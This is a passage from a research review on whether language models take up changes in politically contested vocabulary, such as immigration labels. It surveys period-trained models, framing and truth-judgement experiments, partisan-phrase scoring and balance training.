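| Gemini 3.6 Flash | about 57% | 4.5 years |

Daryani and colleagues averaged the distances over all the countries and found, as Liu and colleagues had, that every model fitted the newest wave best. But the results differed greatly between countries. With three or four waves per country, a random choice would pick the newest about 30% of the time, so Claude's 36% is not much better than chance.

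The lag probably overstates how outdated the models are, because random error can make a model look older than the latest survey but not newer. Still, these results don't suggest that a model automatically reflects the present. Adding the year of the latest survey to the prompt barely changed the accuracy of any of the four models.

### Whether models capture changes in attitudes

A model could match the newest survey without having learned that attitudes were ever different. *ChronoCulture* (Saha, Khurana and colleagues, 2026) tested for this with 10,360 pairs of survey results, each from the same question asked in the same country in an older and a newer year. The surveys covered 72 countries between 1985 and 2022. Six models predicted the percentage of people choosing each answer in each year. To avoid penalizing models for knowing nothing about a country, the researchers kept only the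 three-quarters of questions and countries on which each model did best when given no date.

Where attitudes had changed at least moderately between two survey years, a model's predictions for both years were closer to the same survey in 80–87% of pairs. Each prediction was closer to its own year's survey in only 9–15%. In Canada, for example, attitudes to abortion changed markedly between 1999 and 2022, but Llama-3.3-70B predicted similar answers for both years. When the prompt gave no year, predictions matched the newest survey best in 46–48% of cases, depending on the model.

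Naming a year improved 20–44% of predictions and made a similar share worse, but it helped on average when the year was long ago and attitudes had changed a lot since. If vocabulary works the same way, an instruction to write as people did in 1995 might somewhat change the labels a model uses, while "use current terminology" might change them very little.

Saha and colleagues also show why the most common answer is a poor measure of change. In Bangladesh, the share of people who called army rule "very bad" fell from 70.1% in 1996 to 38.9% in 2018, but it was still the most common answer. The most common answer also stayed the same in 68.2% of the pairs in which attitudes had changed. A model's default label is also a kind of most common answer, so usage could change considerably before the default did, even if the model had learned every step of the change.

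The models did worst on politics. Where attitudes had changed strongly, they correctly predicted the direction of change in 82–94% of cases for questions about family and life priorities, but only about half the time, no better than chance, for questions about democracy and social inequality.

Opinions and vocabulary can also change at different times, as they did in Congress on immigration. A model could therefore express the opinions of one decade in the words of another, and survey questions with fixed answers would not reveal the mismatch.

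## Models trained on text from one period

When a chatbot writes "undocumented immigrant", a reader cannot tell from the answer alone whether the label came from recent web pages, older ones or the people who rated the chatbot's answers. Training separate models on text from different periods is the closest thing to a controlled experiment. If two models have the same design, the same amount of text and the same mix of sources, researchers can attribute any consistent difference in their default wording to the period of the text. They can use such models to test the third link from drift to default wording, which is whether a model absorbs a change in usage. If they then fine-tune all the models in the same way, they can also test the fourth link, which is whether post-training overwrites that change. Researchers have built period models mainly for forecasting and historical research, and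 no known study has scored them on contested political labels.

### The main models

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026, *Introducing talkie*) trained Talkie, the largest period model described so far, on English text published before 1931. They also trained a "modern twin", with the same architecture and amount of computation, on FineWeb, a collection of web pages.

Even this pair differs in more than period. Talkie learned from scanned books, newspapers, patents and court cases, while its twin learned from web pages. Scanning errors also matter, because a model trained on the output of conventional scanning software learns only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions, or 70% after simple cleaning. If Talkie wrote "alien" more often than its twin, the cause might be 1920s usage or just the large number of court cases in its training text. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura,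 Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) points out that no available model differs from a period model only in its cutoff.

*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, a model trained on text published between 1700 and 1913. Almost 98% of that text came from Harvard Library's book collections. Ranke-4B, from the University of Zurich, is a family of models with five training cutoff dates, according to daily.dev. ChronoGPT and similar series have a model for each year.

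| Model | Parameters | Training text | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens | end of 1930 |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens | 1913 |
| Ranke-4B | 4 billion | 80 billion tokens | 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939 and 1946 |
| ChronoGPT and similar series | up to 4 billion | about 100 billion tokens a year | yearly, 1999–2024 |
| TiMaGPT | 117 million | 2.5 billion tokens per model | yearly, 2011–2022 |

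TiMaGPT has the smallest models but the best-documented controls. In *Time Machine GPT*, Drinkall, Rahimikia and colleagues (2024) trained all twelve models from scratch on the same mix of 60% news and 40% Wikipedia, using Wikipedia as it stood at the end of each model's year. A change in the balance between news and encyclopedia articles therefore cannot be mistaken for a change in usage.

Each model still blends several years. Drinkall and colleagues drew the news from the five years before the cutoff, and chose a story with a probability proportional to exp(−D/τ), where D is its age and τ is the length of the window. The newest story was thus e times, or about 2.7 times, as likely to be chosen as the oldest. Suppose the archive held equal amounts of news from every year. The Associated Press dropped "illegal immigrant" in April 2013, about 0.15 of a window before the end of that year,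 so the share of the 2013 model's news from after the ban would be

(1 − e^−0.15) / (1 − e^−1) ≈ 22%

If the 2013 model still preferred the old label, the mix of years in its training text could be the whole explanation.

Drinkall and colleagues also tried a method that needs less computation, continuing to train the 2022 model on a billion tokens from an earlier year. The backdated models still assigned much higher probabilities to "COVID-19" and the names of future national leaders than models trained only on earlier text did. Further training moves a model towards an older period but leaves some of the later text's influence in place.

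Models trained from scratch can also pick up text from after their period by accident. Talkie can give details about the Second World War and the United Nations. TypewriterLM produced an answer about the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced that answer to a library record that dated a long-running series by its first volume. In their test, TypewriterLM's answers showed knowledge of at most 0.6% of the later events. But Luo and colleagues warn that social values from after 1913 would be much harder to detect than facts. A modern editor's introduction to an old book could teach a model present-day terms for racial groups without mentioning any later event.

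### Race and gender in period models

Period models absorb the vocabulary of their time. In *Wieszcz-XIX*, Kocur (2026) trained three small models on Polish text from 1800 to 1918. In the largest, words that entered Polish after 1918 needed about 3.1 more bits per byte than words from the period, which means they were about nine times less probable per byte. Two modern Polish models showed no such gap. When given period text, Kocur's models also kept its spelling, while the modern models did so only in part.

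Models trained on text from one period also reproduce the prejudices of their sources. Kocur's models wrote antisemitic text when the prompt raised the topic, but a sample from a neutral prompt contained none. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) presents a model of Classical Chinese and warns that the model reproduces views on gender, ethnicity and social hierarchy that are offensive today. An article in the Hungarian history magazine Múlt-kor, *Kirekesztő, rasszista és szexista lett a levéltári anyagokon betanított mesterséges intelligencia* (2026), covers Jacob Polay, Chloë Farr and Jessica Jack's analysis of Talkie. The headline calls the model exclusionary, racist and sexist.

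Most of this evidence consists of examples and warnings about attitudes. It does not show which name for a group a model uses by default, since a model could use the most polite term of 1913 in a hostile sentence.

In *Evaluating Short-Term Temporal Fluctuations of Social Biases in Social Media Data*, Zhou, Bollegala and Camacho-Collados (2024) measured bias in a series of masked language models, which fill in blanks in sentences rather than write replies. The models' developers updated the series every three months with new posts from Twitter (now X), and the tests covered March 2020 to September 2022. Zhou and colleagues used pairs of sentences, one stereotyped and one not, and scored each model on a scale where 50 means no overall preference.

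On one benchmark, the overall score varied little, averaging 45.9 with a standard deviation of 1.4 points. The scores for race and sexual orientation varied far more, with standard deviations of 5.8 and 5.4. They tended to move in opposite directions (a correlation of −0.81), so the changes partly cancelled out in the average. On a second benchmark, the score for religion rose from 51 to 63 in two years.

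These movements are hard to interpret because the two benchmarks disagree. Religious bias averaged 42.9 on the first, which is on the anti-stereotyped side, and 56.0 on the second, which is on the stereotyped side. Every model in the series also began as RoBERTa, a model trained on earlier text, and Drinkall and colleagues' experiment suggests that this shared starting point would hide some of the real change.

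### Asking a modern model to write like the past

Training period models would be unnecessary if a modern model could write as people did in 1913 or 1995 on request. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025), in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, tested this with passages from books published between 1905 and 1914. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to continue each passage in the same style, and trained a separate small model to estimate when a text was written. They then compared the distributions of estimated dates for the continuations and the real books using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical.

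GPT-4o scored 0.310 with one example of period prose and 0.350 with twenty (lower is better), so more examples did not help. Its continuations looked like twenty-first-century prose. GPT-1914, a much smaller model trained only on books from 1880 to 1914, scored 0.006. A version of GPT-4o-mini fine-tuned on about two thousand period passages did better still, scoring 0.002.

People were harder to fool. Experts saw four answers to the same question and tried to pick the one from a real period source. They chose it 56% of the time, the fine-tuned model's answer 30% of the time, and an answer from one of the two unmodified models 14% of the time. In an earlier attempt, experts had judged single passages and found the task very difficult. One problem was deciding "How ethnocentric is ethnocentric enough to be plausible for 1914?" Anyone judging whether a label was neutral in 1995 would face a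 similar problem, but could ask people who remember that year.

GPT-4o is now an old model. Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Chronologic*, published a broader test in September 2026, with 866 questions based on English texts from 1831 to 1930. For open models, they measured how probable each model found the real historical answer compared with wrong or anachronistic ones. This allows a direct comparison of Talkie with its modern twin:

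| Model | Filling gaps in period text | Answers in a given style or viewpoint | Knowledge and inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie, base | 39.5% | 24.9% | 44.0% |
| Talkie, after post-training | 37.4% | 23.8% | 25.1% |
| Modern twin, base | 18.2% | 13.6% | 34.1% |
| Qwen 2.5, 72 billion parameters | 10.8% | 8.8% | 38.0% |

Talkie was about twice as accurate as its twin at filling gaps, and much more accurate than a modern model more than five times its size. This is good evidence for the third link in general, since the period and type of training text had a large effect on which wording a model predicted. But when models wrote their own answers, the commercial ones did better than the period ones. Writing a convincing answer takes more than predicting the likely old phrase, and the period models are much less capable overall.

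*Chronologic* also shows why a period has no single neutral usage. One question asks how central the British politician Thomas Macaulay was to Western education in India. The correct answer comes from an Indian nationalist historian writing in 1922, who credits Indians. One of the wrong answers comes from an 1882 report for the colonial government, which credits Macaulay. Both answers are authentic, so a model has to match the speaker as well as the date.

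### How fine-tuning brings modern wording back

Turning a period model into a chat model is hard because no chat transcripts exist from 1913 or 1930, and modern ones would teach it modern language.

Levine and colleagues first turned old etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks and encyclopedias into questions and answers. They then had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge Talkie's replies and trained Talkie towards the ones it rated higher. Claude's average rating for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5, but after this training an earlier version of Talkie wrote in the style of internet lists. Finally, they fine-tuned Talkie on its conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. They acknowledge that feedback from a modern model inevitably makes Talkie's behaviour anachronistic.

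Luo and colleagues tried to prevent this with a rule about vocabulary. They accepted an answer for TypewriterLM's fine-tuning only if every word in it belonged to

V(p) ∪ A

where V(p) is the set of words in the historical passage p on which they based the answer, and A is a short list of grammatical words such as "the" and "this". If a passage from 1890 contained "alien" but not "immigrant", the answer could not use "immigrant". In a comparison on 376 suitable prompts, an automated judge preferred TypewriterLM's answers 46.5% of the time to those of GPT-1900, a period model fine-tuned on unrestricted answers from a modern model. The rule therefore cost little in quality, although the two models also differ in size and training text.

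The rule controls which words may appear in an answer but not which answers end up in the training set. Luo and colleagues had a language model rank or filter the candidates for quality. If that model scored answers lower for using dated terms for women or racial groups, it could have removed many of them, and TypewriterLM would have learned a more polite version of 1913 usage than its sources contain. Luo and colleagues do not report checking for this.

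The *Chronologic* results suggest that fine-tuning mostly preserved Talkie's preference for period wording. Its scores fell by only about two percentage points for filling gaps and one for matching a style or viewpoint. But the test measures how Talkie ranks answers that somebody else wrote, and the wording of its own replies could have changed much more.

### Judging old words by present standards

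Researchers also use modern models to judge old text, as Dutta and colleagues did when they had GPT-4o score television broadcasts from 2013. In *Who Warmed the Archives?*, Creanga and Dinu (2026) tested whether such judgements change with the age of the text. They gave six models 702 quotations about the weather, mostly in German and written between 1500 and 2000. The models scored the temperature in each quotation from −3 (very cold) to +3 (very warm), and the researchers compared these scores with those of climate historians.

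All six models erred towards cold for the earlier quotations and towards warm for those after 1800. The errors shifted towards warm by 0.13 to 0.34 points per century, or 0.65 to 1.7 points over the five centuries. This trend explained only 1–5% of the variation in the errors, but it had the same direction in every model. It hardly changed when Creanga and Dinu removed years and phrases such as "Anno Domini" from the quotations and retested four of the models.

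They conclude that the models were applying present-day assumptions and had not worked out when each quotation was written. But removing the dates leaves old spellings in place, such as "schney" for "Schnee" (snow), so the models could instead have guessed the century from the spelling and assumed that earlier centuries were cold. Either way, a model's idea of a period can distort its reading of a text. For example, a model asked whether "illegal alien" sounded hostile in 1995 might answer from a general belief that people used to be less tolerant.

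Franzese, Benamara and colleagues took precautions against this kind of error when they compiled *HALTT* (November 2026), a list of 19 English words, including "snowflake" and "karen", that gained an insulting sense while keeping a harmless one. They began with more than 21,000 entries from lists of abusive language and reduced them to 2,503 with simpler filters. They then gave a small Qwen model each word's Wiktionary definitions and asked whether at least one was offensive and at least one was not. They hid the word itself because they expected the model to judge a word it recognized by its present reputation and ignore the definitions.

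This step reduced the list to 522 words. A version that included example quotations kept 2,427 because the quotations swayed the model too much. Hiding the word removes the model's associations with it, but present-day editors still wrote the definitions, with a modern view of what counts as offensive.

In the next step, Franzese and colleagues did show the words to two Gemini models. Each model judged them once as an early twentieth-century linguist and once as a modern one, and the researchers looked for words on which the two roles disagreed. The results were very unstable. Two runs of the same model shared about 20% of their words, and runs of the two different models about 5%. The instructions for the historical role gave "snowflake" as an example of a harmless word, so its appearance on the final list proves little. The researchers also put a present-day judgement into these instructions,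 which were meant to exclude such judgements, by describing "eskimo" as offensive. It was the ordinary English name for Arctic peoples at the time.

Franzese and colleagues justify hiding the word by claiming that models tend to treat terms that are offensive today as having always been offensive. They attribute this to modern training text and safety training, and cite *LLM Sensitivity Challenges in Abusive Language Detection*, a 2025 study by Yaqi Zhang, Viktor Hangya and Alexander Fraser that compares instruction-tuned models with models trained on human feedback at detecting abuse. A model that is too quick to call a text abusive may well misjudge old words too, but detecting abuse is a different task from saying whether a word was abusive in 1910. Franzese and colleagues could have tested the claim by running their first step with the words visible, but report no such comparison. The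 claim is plausible, particularly given GPT-4o's difficulty with period style, but the evidence for it is indirect.

### The missing yearly experiment

A direct test would need a separate model for each year from about 2000 to 2025, all with the same architecture, amount of text and mix of sources. Each model's text would come from a short window, so that older documents don't outnumber recent ones. Researchers would give every model the same prompts, such as the opening of a news story about people who crossed a border without permission. Each prompt would end where a label has to come next, without having used one earlier.

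With base models they could read off the probability of each label without collecting thousands of replies. For label k in the model for year y, the score would be

s(k, y) = average over prompts c of [P_y(k | c) / Σⱼ P_y(j | c)]

where the sum covers all the competing labels, such as the four for immigrants without legal status. They would also count each label's share of uses in that year's training text, u(k, y). If s rises and falls with u, the models have absorbed the drift. If u changes and s does not, the third link has failed.

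Two controls would show how much of the movement in scores is noise. One is to train each year's model several times from different random starting points. The other is to shuffle documents between years, as Dubossarsky and colleagues did for word embeddings, and train more models on the shuffled text. Labels whose usage did not change should also keep steady scores.

To test the fourth link, researchers would fine-tune every base model on the same two sets of examples, first one without the contested labels and then an ordinary modern one. If the models still preferred different labels after the first set but all chose the same one after the second, the modern examples would have overwritten what each model learned from its period. Asking the models what year it is would not replace this test, since the year a model states can differ from the one its verb tenses imply.

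The training cost would be modest. Underwood and colleagues estimate that training GPT-1914, which has 774 million parameters, would have cost $1,440 at commercial prices. At that rate, three models for each of 26 years would cost about $112,000, not counting the shuffled controls. Models the size of TiMaGPT's would need about a seventieth of the computation. Finding enough reliably dated text is harder, which is why Drinkall and colleagues used only news and Wikipedia.

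A first version would need no training, because the yearly models of ChronoGPT and TiMaGPT already exist. TiMaGPT's 2012 and 2018 models would be a good pair to start with, because all the news in the first model's training data is from before the Associated Press's ban and all the news in the second's is from after it.

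## Tests of the words current models receive and choose

Outside researchers can only send text to GPT-6 or Claude and study the replies, since they cannot retrain these models on the text of a single year. One method is to change a term in a question and see whether the answer changes. This tests whether a chat model learned the term's associations and kept them through post-training. Another is to let the model choose its own words, which comes closer to measuring its default wording. Both methods describe models at one moment, and their results cannot by themselves show the effect of changing connotations.

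### Changing the terms of a political question

In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) gave ten models pairs of statements that made the same proposal in different political wording. One statement proposed that the UK give military assistance to "the Ukrainian government" in response to "Russia's unprovoked invasion". The other version used "the Kiev regime" and "Russia's special military operation". The pairs came from a collection called POLI-SHIFT and covered ten topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. Not every topic applied in every country, so there were 23 combinations of topic and country.

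The models answered in two formats. In one, they rated their agreement with a statement on a five-point scale. In the other, they answered an open question in at most 50 words, and three of the ten models then scored the stance of every answer on the same scale, without knowing which model had written it. The researchers called one side of each issue "pro" and the other "anti", and measured the effect of the terms as

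F = mean stance with pro-side terms − mean stance with anti-side terms

F is zero if the terms make no difference. Across all ten models and both formats, it averaged 0.74 points. The researchers also counted reversals, in which the change of terms moved an answer from one side of the scale's midpoint to the other. The table separates open-weight models, which anyone can download, from closed ones:

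| | Agree or disagree | Open question | Both formats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap, seven open-weight models | 1.10 | 0.66 | 0.88 |
| Gap, three closed models | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.41 |
| Reversals, open-weight | 24.0% | 9.8% | 16.9% |
| Reversals, closed | 7.3% | 1.2% | 4.2% |

Among the closed models, GPT-6 Luna reversed its position in 20.9% of pairs when rating statements, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so in at most 0.9%. Keeping weights private therefore does not explain the closed models' lower average. None of the three is its developer's most capable model, and all ran with reasoning turned off, so the leading models may behave differently. The reversal rates for open questions also depend on the judge. With a single judge instead of the median of three, the rate for open-weight models ranged from 7.8% to 20.5%, although the average gap stayed positive in every model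 with every judge.

The rival terms are not always synonyms. "Unprovoked" is a claim about how the war began, and anyone who accepts it has a better reason to support military aid, so some of the gap may be a reasonable response to the claim in the question. Immigration had the smallest gap of the ten topics, at 0.28 points, compared with 1.10 for Gaza and 1.01 for gun control. Terms such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants" refer to nearly the same people, so the gap would be small if the models were reacting mainly to differences in content. It could also be small because developers trained their models more carefully on immigration, which the study's design cannot rule out.

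A model could also treat the term as a clue to the user's politics and adjust its answer accordingly. In a separate test, Macmillan-Scott and colleagues put a short biography before a neutrally worded survey question. Changing "conservative" to "liberal" in the biography moved the answers by 0.61 to 1.48 points, depending on the model. So models adapt to a user's stated politics, and a partisan term might give a weaker hint of those politics. Putting the contested terms in a quoted article instead of the user's own question would help separate these explanations. The researchers did not compare base models with chat models either, so they cannot say which stage of training produced the effect.

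A language model proposed the test's pairs of terms and the researchers then reviewed them, so the collection reflects what one recent model and a few political scientists and computer scientists regard as contested now. A phrase that divided the parties in 1995 but sounds ordinary today would probably not appear in it.

Macmillan-Scott and colleagues used questions from the three countries' national election surveys as their neutral condition. When they combined the results for contested terms with those from a separate test of slanted assumptions, pro-side wording moved answers 0.74 points from this baseline (coincidentally the same figure as above) and anti-side wording moved them 0.23 points. This could mean that survey designers' "neutral" wording is closer to the anti side, or that anti-side wording affects the models less. But many of the survey questions also asked about different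 policies, so the distances do not measure wording alone.

### Judging whether a claim is true

Support for a policy may reasonably depend on how a question describes it, but replacing a term with an equivalent one should not change whether a factual claim is true. Jakob, Harbecke and colleagues (2025) tested this in *PolBiX* with German euphemisms and their harsh counterparts. They collected 126 such words from theses, articles and Wikipedia, and used GPT-4o mini to generate 450 more with their counterparts. Then they searched news articles, tweets and fact-checked claims for sentences containing the words, and swapped in the counterparts. In one sentence, "social contributions" became "mandatory contributions".

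Two annotators agreed that 930 of the 3,677 altered sentences, about a quarter, still stated the same fact. They rejected some for mundane reasons, such as the word being inside a quotation or an official title. Others failed because the rival labels had different denotations. For example, "Hartz IV" was one kind of social assistance, so it could not replace the general term.

Six models then judged each version of the 930 claims true or false, three times each. To separate the effect of harsh wording from that of political direction, Jakob and colleagues fitted a model which, leaving out a term for the type of topic, is

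log[p / (1 − p)] = β + α₁g + α₂b + α₃j + α₄j′ + α₅s

Here p is the probability that the model calls the altered claim true, g is 1 if the original claim was true, and b is how often the model called the original true. The term j is 1 if the original word conveys a judgement, and j′ is 1 if its replacement does. The term s is −1 if the replacement shifts the claim to the left, 1 if it shifts it to the right and 0 if it does neither.

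Judgemental replacements made all six models significantly more likely to call a claim false. The replacement's political leaning had a significant effect in only three of them, and not always in the same direction. OpenAI's o4-mini was more likely to believe claims with left-leaning wording on social topics and right-leaning wording on economic ones. Overall, the models were more sceptical of loaded terms from either side.

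Jakob and colleagues told the models to "Evaluate objectively and independently of opinions or political interpretation", but the models still rated claims as less true when they contained judgemental words. In Llama 3.3 70B, the instruction replaced a slight overall preference for left-leaning wording with a preference for right-leaning wording on economic topics.

The finding about judgemental words is stronger than the one about political direction. Five annotators judged which way each replacement leaned politically and agreed only slightly better than chance (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.22, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). On a political test, all five scored as libertarian and most as economically left-wing. If many of their labels were wrong, the errors could have hidden a real political effect. All six models are also at least a generation old.

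Both results could be right for their own tasks. Jakob and colleagues removed every pair in which changing the term changed the facts, while Macmillan-Scott and colleagues kept terms with different implications and asked about policy. The contrast suggests that the shift in POLI-SHIFT comes more from what the terms imply about the world than from party associations alone.

If judgemental wording makes models rate a claim as less likely to be true, changes in connotation could also affect how they assess old documents. In 1995, presidents of both parties would have used the phrase "illegal aliens". A model that now treats the phrase as judgemental might give a factual claim from that year a lower rating than the same claim in modern wording. Nobody seems to have tested this, but a test would need only claims with known dates and a modern paraphrase of each.

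### Partisan phrases in text that models write

For *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, David Rozado had 20 chat models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and six base models write in their own words. He asked each model for policy recommendations on 27 topics, with 30 prompts per topic, and for comments on 290 public figures, with 15 prompts per figure, which produced 5,160 texts per model. A typical policy prompt asked how the United States could refine its policies on a given topic.

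He scored the texts with a version of Gentzkow and Shapiro's partisan-phrase method, using the Congressional Record from 2010 to 2022. For each party he took the 1,000 two-word phrases with the highest chi-square scores, after removing phrases that the New York Times rarely printed in the same years and the hundred that it printed most. The Democratic phrases included "gun violence" and "minimum wage", and the Republican ones "illegal immigrants" and "southern border". He then compared how a model divided its use among the 2,000 phrases with how each party divided its own:

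score = JSD(model, Democrats) − JSD(model, Republicans)

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For two sets of shares p and q, with m halfway between them, it is

JSD(p, q) = ½ Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log(qᵢ/mᵢ)

A negative score means the model's phrasing is closer to the Democrats'. All 20 chat models had negative scores. The base models' scores also tended to be negative, but were much closer to zero.

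On its face, this suggests that pretraining gives a model a slight preference for Democratic phrasing and that post-training strengthens it. If so, post-training would be changing the model's vocabulary, which is relevant to the fourth link from drift to default wording. But Rozado points out that base models often write incoherently, which adds noise and could make a real lean look smaller. A fairer test would compare only fluent base models, each with its own chat version.

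The score also depends on which subjects a model brings up. Suppose the list had only two phrases, "minimum wage" and "tax increases", and that Democrats used them in a ratio of 80 to 20 and Republicans 20 to 80. A model that used them 60 to 40 would have a divergence of 0.035 from the Democrats and 0.125 from the Republicans (using logarithms to base 2), and so a score of −0.09. Although neither phrase is loaded, the model would count as closer to the Democrats because it wrote about wages somewhat more often than about taxes.

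Some prompts may have supplied the phrase. "Voting rights" was both a policy topic and one of the Democratic phrases, so a model could have moved towards the Democrats just by repeating the name of its topic. Other topics, such as Second Amendment rights, may have done the opposite, so the overall effect is unclear.

A score of zero is not necessarily neutral either. Rozado also tested two models he had trained to be partisan. LeftwingGPT used far more Democratic phrases than Republican ones, but RightwingGPT used only slightly more Republican ones. He suggests that Democratic phrases such as "health insurance" might be more common in everyday English than Republican ones such as "fiscal year" or "marine corps". If so, ordinary prose with no political slant would also have a negative score.

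To check the method, he applied it to a million articles that 48 news outlets published between 2017 and 2023. The scores correlated strongly with independent ratings of the outlets' political bias (r = 0.80). This correlation is good evidence that the method can rank sources from left to right, but, as with Gentzkow and Shapiro's newspaper index, the ranking does not show where the neutral point lies.

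The neutrality baseline also depends on the years it covers, 2010 to 2022. Rozado pooled these years, although the presidency changed parties twice during them and some phrases tend to be used more by whichever party is out of power. A phrase used more by one party at first and by the other later might look nonpartisan in the pooled data and be left off the list. The New York Times filter could also exclude a Republican phrase that the newspaper avoided because of its style rules. Because the list ends in 2022, it cannot reflect later changes, such as the immigration agencies' return to "alien" in 2025.

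### Training a model to write more evenly

Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, tried to remove slanted wording instead of only measuring it. They began with a list of 38 techniques that can favour one side without stating an opinion, grouped into seven categories:

- selecting which information to include
- framing and emphasis
- slanted word choice and sentence structure
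- assigning credit and blame
- choosing and describing sources
- deflecting an argument instead of answering it
- demanding more proof from one side than from the other

In the list, choosing between "undocumented immigrant" and "illegal alien" is a framing technique. The word-choice category includes euphemisms and harsh substitutes, emotionally charged words such as "regime" for "government", and phrases that assume what they should prove, such as "the failed policy". According to the list, a label favours whichever side prefers it. Applying that rule requires knowing which side now prefers the label, and the answer may be different for a text from another decade.

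To measure slant, Phan and colleagues paired 50 topics associated with the left with counterparts associated with the right, such as "Immigration Reform" with "Border Security". They gave models the same request about both topics in a pair, for example to write a paragraph on how good the topic is. They combined each pair with four judgements (good, bad, right and wrong) and five sentence patterns, which produced 1,000 pairs of requests. GPT-5.5 then compared the two answers to each pair of requests and rated the difference in treatment as no bias, slight bias or frequent bias. It rated the helpfulness of each answer separately, since a model could otherwise look balanced by refusing or hedging every time.

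| Model | Balance | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3% | 64.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 with instructions to be even-handed | 50.8% | 52.4% |

Training a small model on about a thousand prompts made its answers more balanced and more helpful than those of any larger model in the test. Instructions alone, taken from the system prompt that Anthropic uses on its own website, made Claude's answers more balanced but less helpful.

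The training needed a definition of balance. For each topic, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote one left-leaning answer and one right-leaning answer. It then placed each of Qwen's answers on a scale from 1 (left) to 5 (right), where 3 was halfway between its own two examples. The reward for prompts about balance was

reward = R(b) × H(h)

where b is the position on the scale and h is a separate helpfulness rating. R is highest when b is 3. Because the formula multiplies the two parts, a perfectly balanced answer that helps nobody earns nothing. For the other half of the prompts, the reward depended only on helpfulness.

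Phan and colleagues use as their neutrality baseline the midpoint between two texts that Gemini wrote in 2026, one left-leaning and one right-leaning. They acknowledge that if these examples are lopsided, the trained model will learn a lopsided idea of balance. They checked examples from several models before choosing Gemini, but did not try any written by people.

A midpoint works better for tone than for labels. An answer can be moderately critical, but there is no word halfway between "illegal alien" and "undocumented immigrant". A model could alternate between them, choose "unauthorized immigrant" or avoid mentioning legal status, and each of these choices would affect readers differently. The published scores combine all 38 techniques, so they do not show which of these, if any, Qwen learned to do.

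Comparing pairs of answers can also miss a label that favours one side in both. If a model writes "undocumented immigrant" both when it praises immigration reform and when it praises border security, a judge looking for differences between the answers could easily overlook the term. Default wording is particularly likely to be missed in this way, because the model uses it everywhere.

### The language of the question

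Spanish and Thai each have their own labels for discussing immigration, and each label has its own history. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) tested whether models that try to write neutrally take the same position in every language. They asked 11 models to write ten passages for a position, ten against it and ten neutral ones on each of 14 topics in each of 16 languages, which produced roughly 74,000 passages.

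The researchers converted each passage into an embedding and trained a simple classifier to tell the arguments for the position from those against it. They then applied the classifier to the neutral passages, which gave each one a score between −1 (like the arguments against) and 1 (like the arguments for). They call the average of these scores the neutral point. The model writes the arguments at both ends of the scale, so the researchers do not need an outside definition of neutrality. But the method cannot show whether a reader would find the passages neutral. A loaded label that appears in all 30 passages would not affect the result, because it would not help the classifier tell one side from the other.

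The neutral point varied much more with the language than with the model. Language accounted for 62% of the systematic variation between combinations, topic for 26% and model for 12%. Hardly any of this came from languages that leaned the same way on every topic. A language might be nearer to the supporting arguments on democracy but to the opposing ones on gender. The models shared much of this pattern, and the average of ten predicted the eleventh's results with a correlation of 0.61. Switching to another company's model would therefore not remove the differences.

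The systematic variation was only 12% of the total, however. The other 88% was among passages from the same model on the same topic in the same language, whose prompts differed in wording. The split was the same when Amayuelas and colleagues removed the random element from the models' choice of words, so the cause was the wording of the prompts and not chance. They estimated how far various changes moved the neutral point:

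| Change | Movement of the neutral point |
|---|---|
| Another linking phrase, such as "regarding" for "about" | 0.163 |
| Another language | 0.284 |
| Another model | 0.085 |

Replacing "about" with "regarding" had almost twice as much effect as replacing the model. A study that asked each model one question about immigration and compared the labels in the replies might therefore measure little more than the effect of the question's phrasing.

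Some of the difference between languages may come from translation. The experiment used only one translation of the prompt components from English, made by Claude Opus 4.7. If the translated term for "gender policies" was more loaded in one language than in another, that could have moved the neutral point. Replacing linking phrases moved it less than changing the language did, so translation probably does not explain the whole effect, but replacing a topic word might have a larger effect than replacing a linking phrase.

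An embedding also combines a passage's facts, examples, tone and vocabulary. Human ratings of a sample in four languages matched the classifier fairly well on topic averages but only moderately on single passages. The study is therefore good evidence that the language of the request affects "neutral" text, but weaker evidence that it affects the choice of labels. The researchers had no access to the models' training data, so they could not test whether the differences came from the amount, sources or dates of the text in each language.

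### The missing count of default labels

No published study seems to have counted how often current models write "undocumented immigrant", "illegal immigrant", "unauthorized immigrant" or "illegal alien" when the question contains none of them. Parikh's census of one-word answers comes closest, but it covered things like trees and fruit. Rozado's phrase list includes "illegal immigrants", but his score combines it with 1,999 other phrases, so a model could have a strongly Democratic score and still use the Republican label for immigrants every time.

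It is also unclear what models do when the user supplies a label, such as whether a model asked about "illegal immigrants" repeats the phrase, replaces it or avoids the subject of legal status. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues do not answer this because they scored the stance of the open answers, not their vocabulary. If models usually repeat the user's label, their default wording will matter mainly to people who do not already use one side's terms.

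A first count would not require any new text. Rozado published all the replies that he collected, including 30 on immigration policy from each of the 20 chat models and each of the six base models. If a label made up half of the replies that used any label, and all 30 did so, the margin of error for one model would be

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 30) ≈ 0.18

or 18 percentage points. This is precise enough to identify a label that a model uses almost every time, but not to settle a close contest between two. With 600 replies, the margin for the chat models as a group would be about 4 points if the replies were independent, though replies from the same model probably resemble each other. The models are now old, but for a study of drift that is an advantage. Researchers could put the same prompts to their successors and see whether the labels have changed.

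## What developers and governments call neutral

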